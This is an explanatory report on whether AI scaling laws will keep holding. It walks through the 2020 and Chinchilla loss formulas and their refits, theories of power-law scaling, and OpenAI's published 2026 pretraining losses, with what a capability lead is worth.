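# Will AI scaling laws hold for a long time, and what is a capability lead worth if they do?

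## What is a scaling law, and what would it mean for one to hold?

A scaling law is a curve that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. It relates an AI model's error to the computing power and text used to train it and the number of adjustable values it contains. Researchers at OpenAI published the best-known early curves for language models in 2020, and a team at DeepMind revised them in 2022. Both teams found that, over the range they measured, error fell by a predictable amount as training resources and model size increased.

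How long that goes on matters in practice because companies now spend enormous sums on the assumption that it will continue. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, filed a prospectus for its stock-market listing in October 2026. According to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, the company spent 9.7 billion dollars in half a year on computing for research and future models, against revenue of 16.28 billion. It has also promised to buy at least 475 billion dollars of cloud computing, or as much as 750 billion including chip leases, and it owes much of that however little its customers use. The customers have made few such promises, and many can cut their usage or leave at short notice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the core of the business plan as getting AI to speed up AI research, and reports the company's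 claim that it will otherwise lose to its rivals.

Spending on this scale pays off only if extra resources keep producing better models, rivals take long enough to match those models, and buyers will pay for the difference. Scaling laws bear only on the first condition.

### Loss, compute and the power law

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. To train one, developers split text into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, and have the model repeatedly predict the next token. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct tokens more probable. This phase is called pretraining. Later training is called post-training and includes reinforcement learning, in which developers reward the model for good answers or completed tasks.

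A model's score in pretraining is its loss. At every position in a text, the model assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a large amount of text, preferably text the model has not seen. Lower is better, and the unit is the nat. A loss of 2 nats means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of $e^{-2}$, about 14%, which is the same uncertainty as choosing among about seven equally likely tokens. That number of equally likely choices is called the perplexity, so the loss is also called the log-perplexity. The loss can't reach zero, because nobody can know for certain how a sentence beginning "My neighbour's name is" will continue. The loss that remains because of such uncertainty is called the irreducible loss.

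Compute is the number of arithmetic operations in the training run. Each parameter requires about six operations per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameter. A model with $N$ parameters trained on $D$ tokens therefore takes roughly $C = 6ND$ operations. Over time, better algorithms and data reduce the number of operations needed to reach a given loss. Effective compute accounts for this by multiplying physical compute by the gains from those improvements. If a new method reaches the same loss with a third of the operations, a run of $10^{25}$ operations has an effective compute of $3 \times 10^{25}$ operations under the old method.

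Most scaling laws are power laws. In a power law, multiplying the input by a given factor multiplies the output by another fixed factor, whatever the starting point. If ten times the compute cuts some quantity by 30%, the next tenfold increase cuts what is left by 30% again. Returns diminish because each step takes ten times as much compute as the one before and removes less. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), an essay on pretraining, offers a picture of the underlying process, in which the model is a compressed approximation of its training data and learns common patterns before rarer ones. Why the resulting curve is so simple is a separate question, with several competing theories.

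### The curves of 2020 and 2022

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. For runs that divide their compute well between model size and data, they found

$$L(C) = \left(\frac{C_c}{C}\right)^{0.050}$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $C$ is the compute and $C_c$ is a constant of about $3.1 \times 10^8$ petaflop-days. (A petaflop-day is $8.64 \times 10^{19}$ operations, a day's work for a machine that performs $10^{15}$ a second.) The constant is the compute at which the formula gives a loss of one nat, and its value depends on how one splits text into tokens. The important number is the exponent. Similar formulas relate the loss to the number of parameters (with an exponent of 0.076) and to the amount of data (0.095) when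 that resource is the bottleneck.

With an exponent of 0.050, loss falls slowly as compute grows. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by $10^{-0.05}$, or 0.89, a cut of 11%. Halving the loss takes $2^{1/0.05} = 2^{20}$ times the compute, a little over a million. At constant prices, if one run cost a million dollars, a run with half the loss would cost about a trillion.

That isn't a forecast, though. The formula has no floor, so enough compute would drive the loss toward zero, which Kaplan and colleagues pointed out is impossible for real text. Their compute and data formulas eventually contradict each other, and from this they estimated that the trend would break at or before about $10^4$ petaflop-days and a loss of 1.7, give or take a factor of ten in the compute. Their formula gives a loss of 2.66 for a run of one petaflop-day. Half of that is 1.33, well past the point where they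 expected the formula to fail.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues then trained more than 400 models, the largest above 16 billion parameters, for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They concluded that developers had been building models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. The 2020 advice for a tenfold increase in compute was to make the model 5.5 times larger and the text 1.8 times longer. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow by the same factor, a little over three. They argued that the results differed partly because the 2020 runs all reduced the size of their training updates on the same schedule, which made training on less text look less effective than it was. To test their conclusion, they trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat Gopher, a model four times its size trained with the same compute,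 on a wide range of tasks.

Their formula for the loss, now usually called the Chinchilla law, has a floor:

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

The fitted value of $E$, the irreducible loss, is 1.69. The term $A/N^{\alpha}$, with $A = 406.4$ and $\alpha = 0.34$, is the penalty for having only $N$ parameters. The term $B/D^{\beta}$, with $B = 410.7$ and $\beta = 0.28$, is the penalty for training on only $D$ tokens. For Chinchilla itself, the formula gives a loss of $1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163$, or about 1.94 nats, of which more parameters and data could remove at most about 0.25.

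Halving that quarter of a nat means halving both penalties. The model has to grow by a factor of $2^{1/0.34}$, about 7.7, and the text by $2^{1/0.28}$, about 11.9. Compute is proportional to model size times the amount of text, so it rises about 91-fold. The total loss drops by only 6%, from 1.94 to 1.81.

The factors of a million and 91 are compatible because the million is for halving the entire loss, including the part that nothing can remove, while the 91 is for halving only the part above the floor. The exponents differ for the same reason. As compute grows, the reducible part of the Chinchilla loss falls with an exponent of $\alpha\beta/(\alpha+\beta)$, about 0.154. At a total loss of 2.5, which the 2020 formula gives for a run of a few petaflop-days, about a third of the loss lies above Chinchilla's floor. A third of 0.154 is about 0.05, so a researcher who fitted a curve with no floor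 in that region would get roughly the exponent that Kaplan and colleagues got.

*A Quick Note on AI Scaling Asymptotes* writes both laws as functions of compute alone, which makes it easy to see where they part. Its formulas give these losses:

| Training compute (operations) | 2020 law | Chinchilla law |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{18}$ | 3.32 | 3.55 |
| $10^{21}$ | 2.35 | 2.34 |
| $10^{24}$ | 1.66 | 1.91 |
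| $10^{27}$ | 1.18 | 1.77 |
| $10^{30}$ | 0.83 | 1.72 |

The two teams used different text and different tokens, so the shapes of their curves are comparable but the levels strictly aren't. The curves nearly coincide at $10^{21}$ operations but are far apart at $10^{27}$, so a good fit over the measured range is weak evidence about what happens well beyond it.

The floor is also uncertain. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from the colours in a published chart and refitted the formula, getting a floor of 1.82 and exponents of 0.35 and 0.37. The original fitting procedure had stopped too early, as its developers later confirmed, and had produced error bars so narrow that they would have required some 600,000 training runs. On the corrected fit, halving the reducible part takes about 49 times the compute. The two fits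 give similar values for Chinchilla's loss (1.94 and 1.97), but although they draw on the same experiments, they differ greatly on how much further the loss could fall, with 0.25 nats left in the original fit and 0.16 in the corrected one.

Such problems are common. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, surveyed more than 50 papers on scaling, 45 of which fit a power law, and found that most omit details another team would need to reproduce the work and that changes in the setup can change the conclusion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the Chinchilla recipe of about 20 tokens per parameter minimises training loss for a fixed training budget but ignores the cost of running the model. Developers who expect many users therefore train smaller models on far more text. Both laws established the form of the curve, but their specific numbers depend on the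 models and data used to fit them, so they are best treated as historical results.

### Three things that "holding" can mean

In late 2024 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, spoke of a debate over whether the industry had hit a wall with scaling laws, and said that "these are not physical laws". A few weeks earlier the investor Marc Andreessen had said that models were running into the same ceiling on capabilities. Nadella was talking about a curve fitted to data and Andreessen about what models can do, so either could be right even if the other was wrong. An essay in Fortune (2025) nevertheless presented both remarks as signs of one problem.

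In the narrowest sense, a scaling law holds if the curve fitted to smaller training runs correctly predicts the loss of the next run, ten times larger. A single well-documented run can test this.

In a broader sense, a scaling law holds if lower loss keeps bringing useful abilities. The formulas above predict only loss. Kaplan and colleagues left open whether continued improvement in loss would carry over to the language tasks people care about. They also noted that a smooth decline in loss could hide abrupt gains in what a model can do, much as smooth economic growth doesn't reveal the inventions behind it. They suggested that distance from the floor might be a better measure than total loss, because a small step near the floor could matter a great deal. So we can't tell from the loss alone whether the 6% drop in the Chinchilla example is trivial or transformative.

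Investors mostly take a scaling law holding to mean that models get noticeably better every year because the inputs keep growing. With two invented growth rates, the same curve gives very different timelines. The 91-fold increase in effective compute that halves the reducible loss would take two years if compute grew tenfold a year, and eleven years if it grew by half each year.

Each of these can fail while the others hold. If the chips, electricity or money for ever larger runs run out, yearly progress will slow sharply, even though the curve keeps its shape and any further drop in loss would still be worth having. Alternatively, loss could keep falling exactly as predicted, but with the gains now coming from rare names and formatting quirks that no user cares about. Lower loss would then no longer be useful, but models may still improve every year if developers put their growing budgets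 into post-training.

The pretraining curve might also bend early. Even then, the remaining drops in loss could still bring new skills, and post-training could again account for the yearly gains. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, find that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after initial training, though extra compute in initial training still helps. They consider it plausible that progress up to 2030 slows because data or energy runs short, continues at its recent pace, or accelerates sharply because AI speeds up AI research. Any of these could happen while the pretraining curve keeps its shape.

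### Three views of where this leads

On the long-persistence view, scaling will keep producing valuable new abilities for a decade or more, so the leader can always sell something its rivals can't yet offer.

On the early-saturation view, technical gains fade soon or buyers stop needing them, so models converge and prices fall towards cost. Raffel (2026) raises the second possibility in *When will language models be good enough?* with the example of airliners, which had improved for so many years before the Boeing 747 that people expected them to keep getting faster.

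On the fast-following view, scaling continues but rivals match each new model within months, so the leading company earns a premium only briefly. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) leans this way, describing Anthropic's lead as potentially short-lived ("could be fleeting") in a market unlikely to have a single winner. If this view is right, the scaling laws could hold in every sense and the leading company could still struggle to recover what it spent to get ahead.

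## Is there a reason for the curves to continue, and where might they bend?

A fitted curve summarises past training runs, so we need a further reason to trust it for runs a thousand times larger than any of those. That reason could be a record of correct predictions, or an explanation of why loss follows a power law, which would also indicate where the law stops holding.

Epoch AI's *Scaling Laws Literature Review* notes that early theorists often expected error to fall as a power of the amount of training data, with an exponent of 1 or 1/2. Measured exponents are usually smaller. Halving the reducible part of the error takes twice the data if the exponent is 1, four times the data if it is 1/2, and about twelve times if it is 0.28, as in the Chinchilla law. A good theory therefore has to explain both why error follows a power law and why the exponents are so small.

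### A long tail of skills

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, start from the hypothesis that a network's knowledge comes in discrete chunks, which they call quanta. A quantum might be a rule of grammar or a single fact. Some are useful in nearly every sentence and others in one document in a million. Suppose that a model learns them in order of usefulness, and that text calls for the $k$-th most common one at a rate proportional to $k^{-(1+\alpha)}$. A model that has learned the first $n$ still fails on all the others, whose combined frequency is proportional to

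$$\sum_{k>n} k^{-(1+\alpha)} \approx \frac{n^{-\alpha}}{\alpha}$$

This is a power law in $n$. If each skill takes up a fixed number of parameters, the reducible loss falls as model size to the power $-\alpha$. The model may acquire each skill abruptly, but there are so many skills that the total loss falls smoothly.

The same reasoning gives an exponent for data. A model must see a skill some minimum number of times to learn it, so the rarest skill it can learn from $D$ tokens has a frequency proportional to $1/D$. That makes $n$ proportional to $D^{1/(1+\alpha)}$ and the data exponent $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$. This link between the two exponents makes the theory testable, and it does only moderately well on this test. In the corrected Chinchilla fit, the exponent for model size is 0.35, so the data exponent should be 0.26, but it is 0.37. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) similarly reports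 that the quanta model predicts the exponent for model size accurately but usually underestimates the one for training steps. In the theory's favour, Michaud and colleagues sorted the behaviour of real language models into skills and tentatively found that the frequencies roughly follow the power law it needs.

If this explanation is right, the law holds as long as there is a tail of unlearned skills. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* gives two limits that could end it earlier: the model's capacity and the strength of the training signal, which fades as patterns become rarer.

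The end of the tail might come without warning. Suppose only $K$ skills exist. After a model has learned $n$ of them, its remaining possible gain is proportional to $n^{-\alpha} - K^{-\alpha}$. The second term is a constant, so anyone fitting a curve would count it as part of the floor. Until the model learned the last skill, the loss would follow a perfect power law towards a floor slightly lower than the real one. Then it would go flat.

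### The geometry of the data

Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, derive a power law without discrete skills. They assume that the data lie on a smooth surface with $d$ dimensions, usually far fewer than the raw data have. A trained model fits the training examples and fills in between them, much as a weather map fills in between stations. With $D$ examples, the distance from a new point to the nearest example shrinks as $D^{-1/d}$, so halving it takes $2^d$ times as many examples. The error grows as a power of that distance, typically the fourth or higher if the model is a good piecewise linear approximation, which gives an exponent of about $4/d$. More parameters help in the same way, because they let the model divide the surface into smaller pieces. A small exponent then means that the surface has many dimensions, and an exponent of 0.34 would correspond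 to about twelve.

They also derive the law from the data's spectrum, which ranks features by how much of the variation in the data each accounts for. In a simplified linear model, if the $i$-th feature accounts for an amount proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, the loss falls as a power law with exponent $\alpha$ in both data and model size. This is again a long tail, of features instead of skills.

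When Bahri and colleagues generated data with a known number of dimensions $d$, the exponents matched $4/d$, but the relationship was less clear on standard image datasets. The theory is even harder to apply to text, because a sequence of separate tokens has no obvious smooth surface.

The law should continue for as long as finer resolution reveals more structure of the same kind. But a spectrum with a steady slope over its first million features might not keep that slope over the next billion, and the loss curve would bend where the spectrum does. The curve also flattens if developers add data while holding the model's size fixed. The loss then approaches a limit set by the model, and its distance from that limit shrinks in proportion to $1/D$. The slow, steady decline requires both model size and data to grow.

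Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, work from two measurable properties of language. Knowing more of the preceding text makes the next token easier to predict, with diminishing returns: the uncertainty that more context could still remove falls as $n^{-\gamma}$, where $n$ is the number of preceding tokens. But a model can use a token $n$ places back only if it has seen enough text to distinguish a real correlation at that distance from chance. Correlations weaken as $n^{-\beta}$, while the chance fluctuations in $P$ tokens of training text shrink as $P^{-1/2}$. Setting the two equal gives a usable context that grows as $P^{1/(2\beta)}$, and hence

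$$L - L_\infty \propto P^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}$$

where $L_\infty$ is the irreducible loss. On TinyStories, a collection of simple machine-written stories, they measured $\gamma = 0.325$ and $\beta = 0.88$, which predicts an exponent of 0.185. On Wikipedia articles the prediction was 0.141. Small models trained on each collection followed the predicted slopes. The prediction isn't wholly independent of those models. Direct counting can't yield $\gamma$ in practice, so Cagnetta and colleagues estimated it from the way the loss of the model trained on the most text falls as it sees more context. They did not use the way loss falls with more training text, which is what the theory predicts. At the TinyStories exponent, doubling the usable context takes 3.4 times the text, and halving the reducible loss takes 42 times.

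This theory predicts that the curve will bend where the usable context approaches the longest text the model can take in. The curve would also bend where the way correlations fade changes, as it does in the Wikipedia articles at a distance of about 32 tokens. The tests reached a usable context of only a few tens of tokens. Leading models take in 100,000 or more and train on trillions, and Cagnetta and colleagues leave open whether the mechanism still operates at that scale.

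### Power laws without a long tail

All of these explanations trace the power law in the loss to some regularity in the data. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, tested whether the data need any such regularity. They joined about 8,000 points at random with some 50,000 links, and generated sequences by stepping repeatedly from a point to a randomly chosen neighbour. They trained small transformers, the standard design for language models, to predict the next point. The points have similar numbers of neighbours, so the sequences have no long tail, and correlations within them decay exponentially.

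The loss followed a power law anyway, with an exponent of about 1.03 for model size and 0.75 for data. An exponential curve fitted much worse, with 24 times the squared error for data and nearly seven times for model size. Barkeshli and colleagues then used text that was progressively closer to real language. The exponent for model size was 0.98 on text generated from the frequencies of word pairs, 0.55 on text written by a one-layer transformer and 0.50 on text written by a two-layer one. Real text also gave about 0.50 under the same training settings.

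This result weakens an argument that the curves will continue. The random network contains a finite table of probabilities, and a model that has learned the whole table can't improve further. Until then, its loss curve has the same form as the curve for language, so a clean power law is poor evidence that a long tail of unlearned patterns remains. The result doesn't refute the theories based on long tails, since language does have them and several mechanisms can produce the same kind of curve.

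Barkeshli and colleagues suspect that scaling laws arise partly because larger models make good solutions easier to find during training. They suggest that the power law in model size might disappear if models of every size were tuned perfectly, because small models often fail to learn things they could in principle represent. If so, the law partly describes current training methods and could change if those methods change.

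Liu's *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy* offers another explanation based on the model. A language model has to represent far more features than its width, which is the number of values it uses to represent each token. The features therefore overlap and interfere, and this interference adds a part to the loss that is inversely proportional to the width. That part should vanish once a model is wide enough to keep its features apart, though it is unclear how wide that is.

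### Bends, real and apparent

A loss curve that approaches a floor bends even when the scaling law holds. On logarithmic axes, a pure power law is a straight line, but adding a floor, the irreducible loss, makes it flatten out, so someone who expects a straight line will see a slowdown that the law already includes. Leaving out the floor, as the 2020 law did, also distorts the fit. When Barkeshli and colleagues refitted losses from Pythia, a family of open models, omitting the floor changed the exponent by nearly a factor of two, and they warn that it can understate the exponent by more than that.

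A real bend is a change in the exponent. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, propose a formula for curves that pass smoothly from one power law to another. With a single break it is

$$y = a + b\,x^{-c_0}\left(1 + \left(\frac{x}{d}\right)^{1/f}\right)^{-c_1 f}$$

Here $y$ is the loss or another measure of performance, $x$ is the resource and $a$ is the limit that performance approaches. Well below $x = d$ the exponent is $c_0$, and well above it the exponent is $c_0 + c_1$, so a negative $c_1$ means a slowdown. The value of $f$ sets how gradual the change is. Caballero and colleagues fitted this formula and four simpler ones to smaller runs and checked them against larger runs. This formula extrapolated best on 69% of the image tasks and 75% of the language tasks. Many of the curves showed scores on particular tasks, which bend more readily than curves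 of pretraining loss.

The formula's success gives only limited reassurance. Caballero and colleagues acknowledge that it can fit any smooth curve if given enough breaks. Also, runs that end well short of a sharp break contain almost no information about it. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) makes the related point that extrapolating from a single best-fitting curve is inherently uncertain, even when the curve allows for breaks.

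In *Practical Scaling Laws*, Bryant and Liu (2026) measured prediction errors on five published collections of language-model runs. They hid roughly the tenth of each collection that used the most compute, then predicted the hidden losses from the rest. The Chinchilla formula typically missed by about 2% on two of the collections (one of them Chinchilla's own), 4% on a third and 9% to 10% on the other two. At a loss of 2.3 nats, 2% is about 0.05 nats, or roughly a tenth of the remaining reducible loss. Bryant and Liu's formula did better on all five. It includes a penalty for models that are too large for the available text, so when text is scarce the curve levels off above the irreducible loss.

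### One set of runs, several curves

The Chinchilla replication shows how much a scaling law depends on how it is fitted. Besiroglu and colleagues traced part of the original formula's poor fit to rounding. The original paper gave the data exponent as 0.28 instead of the fitted 0.2849, which inflates the data penalty by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The original fit also implied that developers should use about 70 tokens per parameter, although DeepMind had trained Chinchilla on 20. The corrected fit agrees with 20, but for runs of $10^{26}$ operations or more it is compatible with any ratio from 4 to 40.

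Besiroglu and colleagues had also excluded five unusual runs that used very little text for their model size. Adding them back to the other 240 raises the estimated floor from 1.82 to 1.89 and the data exponent from 0.37 to 0.45. Essentially the same experiments therefore give a floor of 1.69, 1.82 or 1.89, depending on the analysis.

The main practical finding, that model size and training text should increase at the same rate, holds up better. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) measured the published chart again and estimated that the exponent for how model size should grow with compute is about 0.50, which is consistent with that advice. The uncertainty range was about 0.045 wide, compared with roughly 0.001 in the original.

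Much of the disagreement between the 2020 and 2022 advice comes from how parameters were counted. Barkeshli and colleagues trained a set of two-layer models and counted their parameters in two ways. When they left out the parameters that convert tokens into the model's internal values, the best model size grew as compute to the power 0.74, close to the 2020 result. When they included those parameters, the best model size and the amount of data grew at nearly the same rate, as in the 2022 result. Their fitted values also shifted with the range of runs they included, even on Chinchilla's data.

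### Another thousandfold

Like the laws of 2020 and 2022, the two fits to Chinchilla's runs agree within the measured range but diverge beyond it. The first two columns of losses below use the original and corrected Chinchilla fits, with compute split optimally between model size and amount of training text. The third uses the corrected fit with a hypothetical break at $10^{23}$ operations, where the exponent of the reducible loss halves from 0.178 to 0.089 ($f = 0.5$).

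| Training compute (operations) | Original fit | Corrected fit | Corrected fit with invented break |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{21}$ | 2.30 | 2.31 | 2.31 |
| $10^{24}$ | 1.90 | 1.96 | 1.99 |
| $10^{27}$ | 1.76 | 1.86 | 1.91 |

A run of $10^{21}$ operations calls for a model of two to three billion parameters and 60 to 75 billion tokens, well inside the range of the experiments. The two fits' predicted losses at that scale differ by 0.01 nats, which is about as precisely as Besiroglu and colleagues could read losses from the chart.

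With a thousand times more compute, the gap between the original and corrected curves widens to 0.06 nats. If the corrected curve is right, a developer who used the original to budget for a loss of 1.90 would need about 21 times the budgeted compute. After a further thousandfold increase, the original curve gives a loss of 1.76, which no amount of compute could reach on the corrected curve because its floor is 1.82.

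The invented break is even harder to detect in advance. At $10^{22}$ operations it changes the loss by about 0.0001 nats, which is far too little to notice. At $10^{27}$ operations, the reducible loss is more than twice what it would have been without the break.

### What the record is worth

Still, scaling laws have a good record. Kaplan and colleagues reported trends that spanned more than seven orders of magnitude. OpenAI then built GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as Kaplan and colleagues' largest model. Bryant and Liu note that the Chinchilla formula and its close relatives have fit runs across many orders of magnitude, as long as text was plentiful and each model trained on it only once. However, a fit to finished runs is weaker evidence than a correct forecast.

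Laplace's rule of succession gives a crude estimate of how likely such a record is to continue. The estimate assumes that each tenfold increase in compute is a trial with the same unknown chance of a break, and that we start with no view about that chance. After seven trials without a break, the probability of getting through the next one is 8/9, and the probability of getting through the next three is 8/11, or about 73%. Four more successes would raise the probability of getting through the following three only to 80%.

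The assumptions are generous. Developers have changed their data, model designs and training methods and fitted new curves each time, so only the general form of the law has survived, not its constants. People are also more likely to publish clean curves than messy ones.

Each explanation of scaling makes a continued decline in loss plausible under its own assumptions, but none shows that those assumptions hold at the next scale. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) describes a substantial gap between theory and experiment across deep learning, which often succeeds where the conditions of the existing proofs don't hold.

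For a well-controlled family of models, extrapolating the loss over the next tenfold increase in compute looks fairly safe. Over a thousandfold increase, the loss will more likely than not keep falling along a curve of the familiar shape, but its level is much less certain. The two Chinchilla fits differ by about 0.1 nats at $10^{27}$ operations, which is a large gap because, by the same fits, only 0.14 to 0.21 nats of improvement remained after $10^{24}$.

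## Has training loss kept falling at the leading companies?

In November 2024 The Information reported that Orion, the model OpenAI intended as the successor to GPT-4, had improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Reuters then quoted Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist until earlier that year, as saying that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. It was the company's largest model yet and cost developers 15 to 30 times as much as GPT-4o. Within two months OpenAI announced that it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from its service for developers and pointed them to the cheaper GPT-4.1. Many observers took this as confirmation that pretraining had plateaued, but outsiders couldn't check whether training loss was still falling, because the leading companies kept their loss figures secret.

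### What OpenAI published

OpenAI ended that secrecy on 22 November 2026, when its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the losses of 13 base models (models that have only been pretrained) in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He wants developers to agree on levels of loss that none of them will go below until they can monitor their models well enough, and he judged this urgent enough to justify showing competitors where OpenAI stands.

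OpenAI measured every model on the same sample of its own internal code, which it keeps out of the training data. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that the company has tracked this kind of score since at least 2019 and has used internal code since GPT-3.5. Questions from public tests often leak into the training data. For that reason, according to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*, loss on private code became the GPT-4.5 team's main measure of progress.

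The figures below come from a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *AI開発に共通の上限を、OpenAI主任科学者が提案 指標「パープレキシティ」の社内値を公開* (2026). The last column lists the abilities OpenAI marked on its chart.

| Date | Model | Loss | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | GPT-3.5 | 0.986 | Fluent conversation |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 0.913 | Does better if it thinks before answering |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.909 | |
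| May 2024 | GPT-4o, o1 | 0.904 | |
| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | |
| April 2025 | GPT-4.1, o3 | 0.902 | |
| August 2025 | GPT-5, GPT-5.1 | 0.893 | |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 0.888 | |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4 | 0.871 | Useful programmer |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 0.848 | |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.828 | Cybersecurity expert |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 0.783 | |
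| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | Solved a Millennium Prize problem |
| November 2026 | Unreleased internal model | 0.732 | |

If these losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next token a probability of 37% and GPT-6.2 Astra gave it 47%. This is equivalent to choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens for GPT-3.5 and 2.1 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Both losses are much lower than Chinchilla's 1.9 nats, mainly because they were measured on code, which is more predictable than prose, so they aren't comparable with Chinchilla's.

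The loss fell quickly, then barely at all, then quickly again. It dropped by 0.073 in the year between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Over the next 33 months, up to GPT-5.2, it dropped by 0.025, or less than 0.01 a year. In the 11 months from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 Astra, it dropped by 0.127. The slowdown reported in late 2024 was therefore real, at least in the models OpenAI was releasing, but it has ended.

For a year after GPT-4.5 came out, until February 2026, no other released OpenAI model matched its loss. GPT-4.1, which OpenAI offered in its place, was worse at predicting code. So the larger model did achieve a lower loss. Its withdrawal is evidence that customers wouldn't pay enough to cover the cost of running it, which doesn't count against the scaling law. The withdrawal also means that the flat stretch partly reflects which models OpenAI chose to sell.

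The abilities in the last column deserve some caution because OpenAI attached them after the fact. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Several of the abilities also depend on later training. For example, o1 has the same loss as GPT-4o but is much more capable.

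The last label on OpenAI's chart refers to one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous problems in mathematics that each carry a million-dollar prize. The chart doesn't name the problem, but in September 2026 the company had announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, in the case where a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 copies of an internal model had worked on it. Pachocki writes that OpenAI's tests began to produce breakthroughs on open mathematical problems once the company switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76.

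He expects still more transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't say which. The internal model's loss is 0.032 above that range, which is less than OpenAI's loss fell between July and September 2026.

### Two straight lines

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They fitted two straight lines that meet at a break:

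$$L(t) = \begin{cases} a - b_1 t & \text{before the break, } t < \tau \\ a - b_1 \tau - b_2 (t - \tau) & \text{after it} \end{cases}$$

Here $t$ is the release date, $a$ is the starting level, $b_1$ and $b_2$ are the yearly falls before and after the break, and $\tau$ is the date of the break. The fitting procedure adjusts $a$, $b_1$, $b_2$ and $\tau$ until the lines pass as close as possible to the 13 released models. Cotra and colleagues left the internal model out of the fit. The fitted break is in February 2026, with a fall of about 0.022 a year before it and 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

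OpenAI would get from the internal model to 0.70 in about two and a half months at the faster rate, or nearly a year and a half at the slower one.

The factor of seven depends heavily on which earlier models set the baseline. A straight line through the eight models up to GPT-5.2 falls by 0.022 a year, but much of that comes from the step between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Without GPT-3.5, the line falls by only about 0.010 a year, and the speed-up looks more like sixteenfold. Compared with the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone, the 2026 pace is only about twice as fast. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that METR puts the speed-up at roughly four to ten times and notes that scores on a broad index of capabilities did not speed up to match.

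This kind of fit also can't establish that anything changed abruptly, because it would return two lines and a date where they meet even if the rate had increased gradually. One way to test for a real break is to fit several kinds of curve to the early data and see which best predicts the later data. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) did this with eight kinds of curve on four measures of capability. Progress had clearly sped up on three of the four, and a pair of straight lines fitted those three best overall. But several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not determine the rate of growth. Only five released models come after OpenAI's break, so there is even less evidence to distinguish a sharp turn from a gradual one.

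The dates are also a problem because companies finish pretraining a model some time before they release it. The model that solved the Navier–Stokes problem was in use by early September. If it shared its pretraining with GPT-6.2 Astra, as the chart's label suggests, OpenAI had reached 0.761 at least two months before the date on the chart. Loss would then have fallen faster than the fitted line shows, and it would be unclear how much further it had fallen since. If the delay varies between models, it can also create an apparent break in the trend or hide a real one.

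### Faster research or a backlog?

There is little doubt that the curve steepened in 2026, but whether it stays steep depends on the cause. If research has become faster, for example because AI models now do some of it, loss could keep falling at this rate or faster. If OpenAI was instead catching up after a bad period, the fall should slow once it has caught up.

There is some evidence that AI models have begun to contribute to the fall in training loss. 日本時事新聞 summarises a survey of pretraining staff in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Most of the fall had happened by GPT-6 Astra, and the staff said that people had come up with every idea they considered important for that model. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, and some credited Codex with an important insight. Pachocki agrees that AI contributed meaningfully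 to the design of the latest models, but he attributes most of the acceleration to long-running research and investment in computing, and only part to automation.

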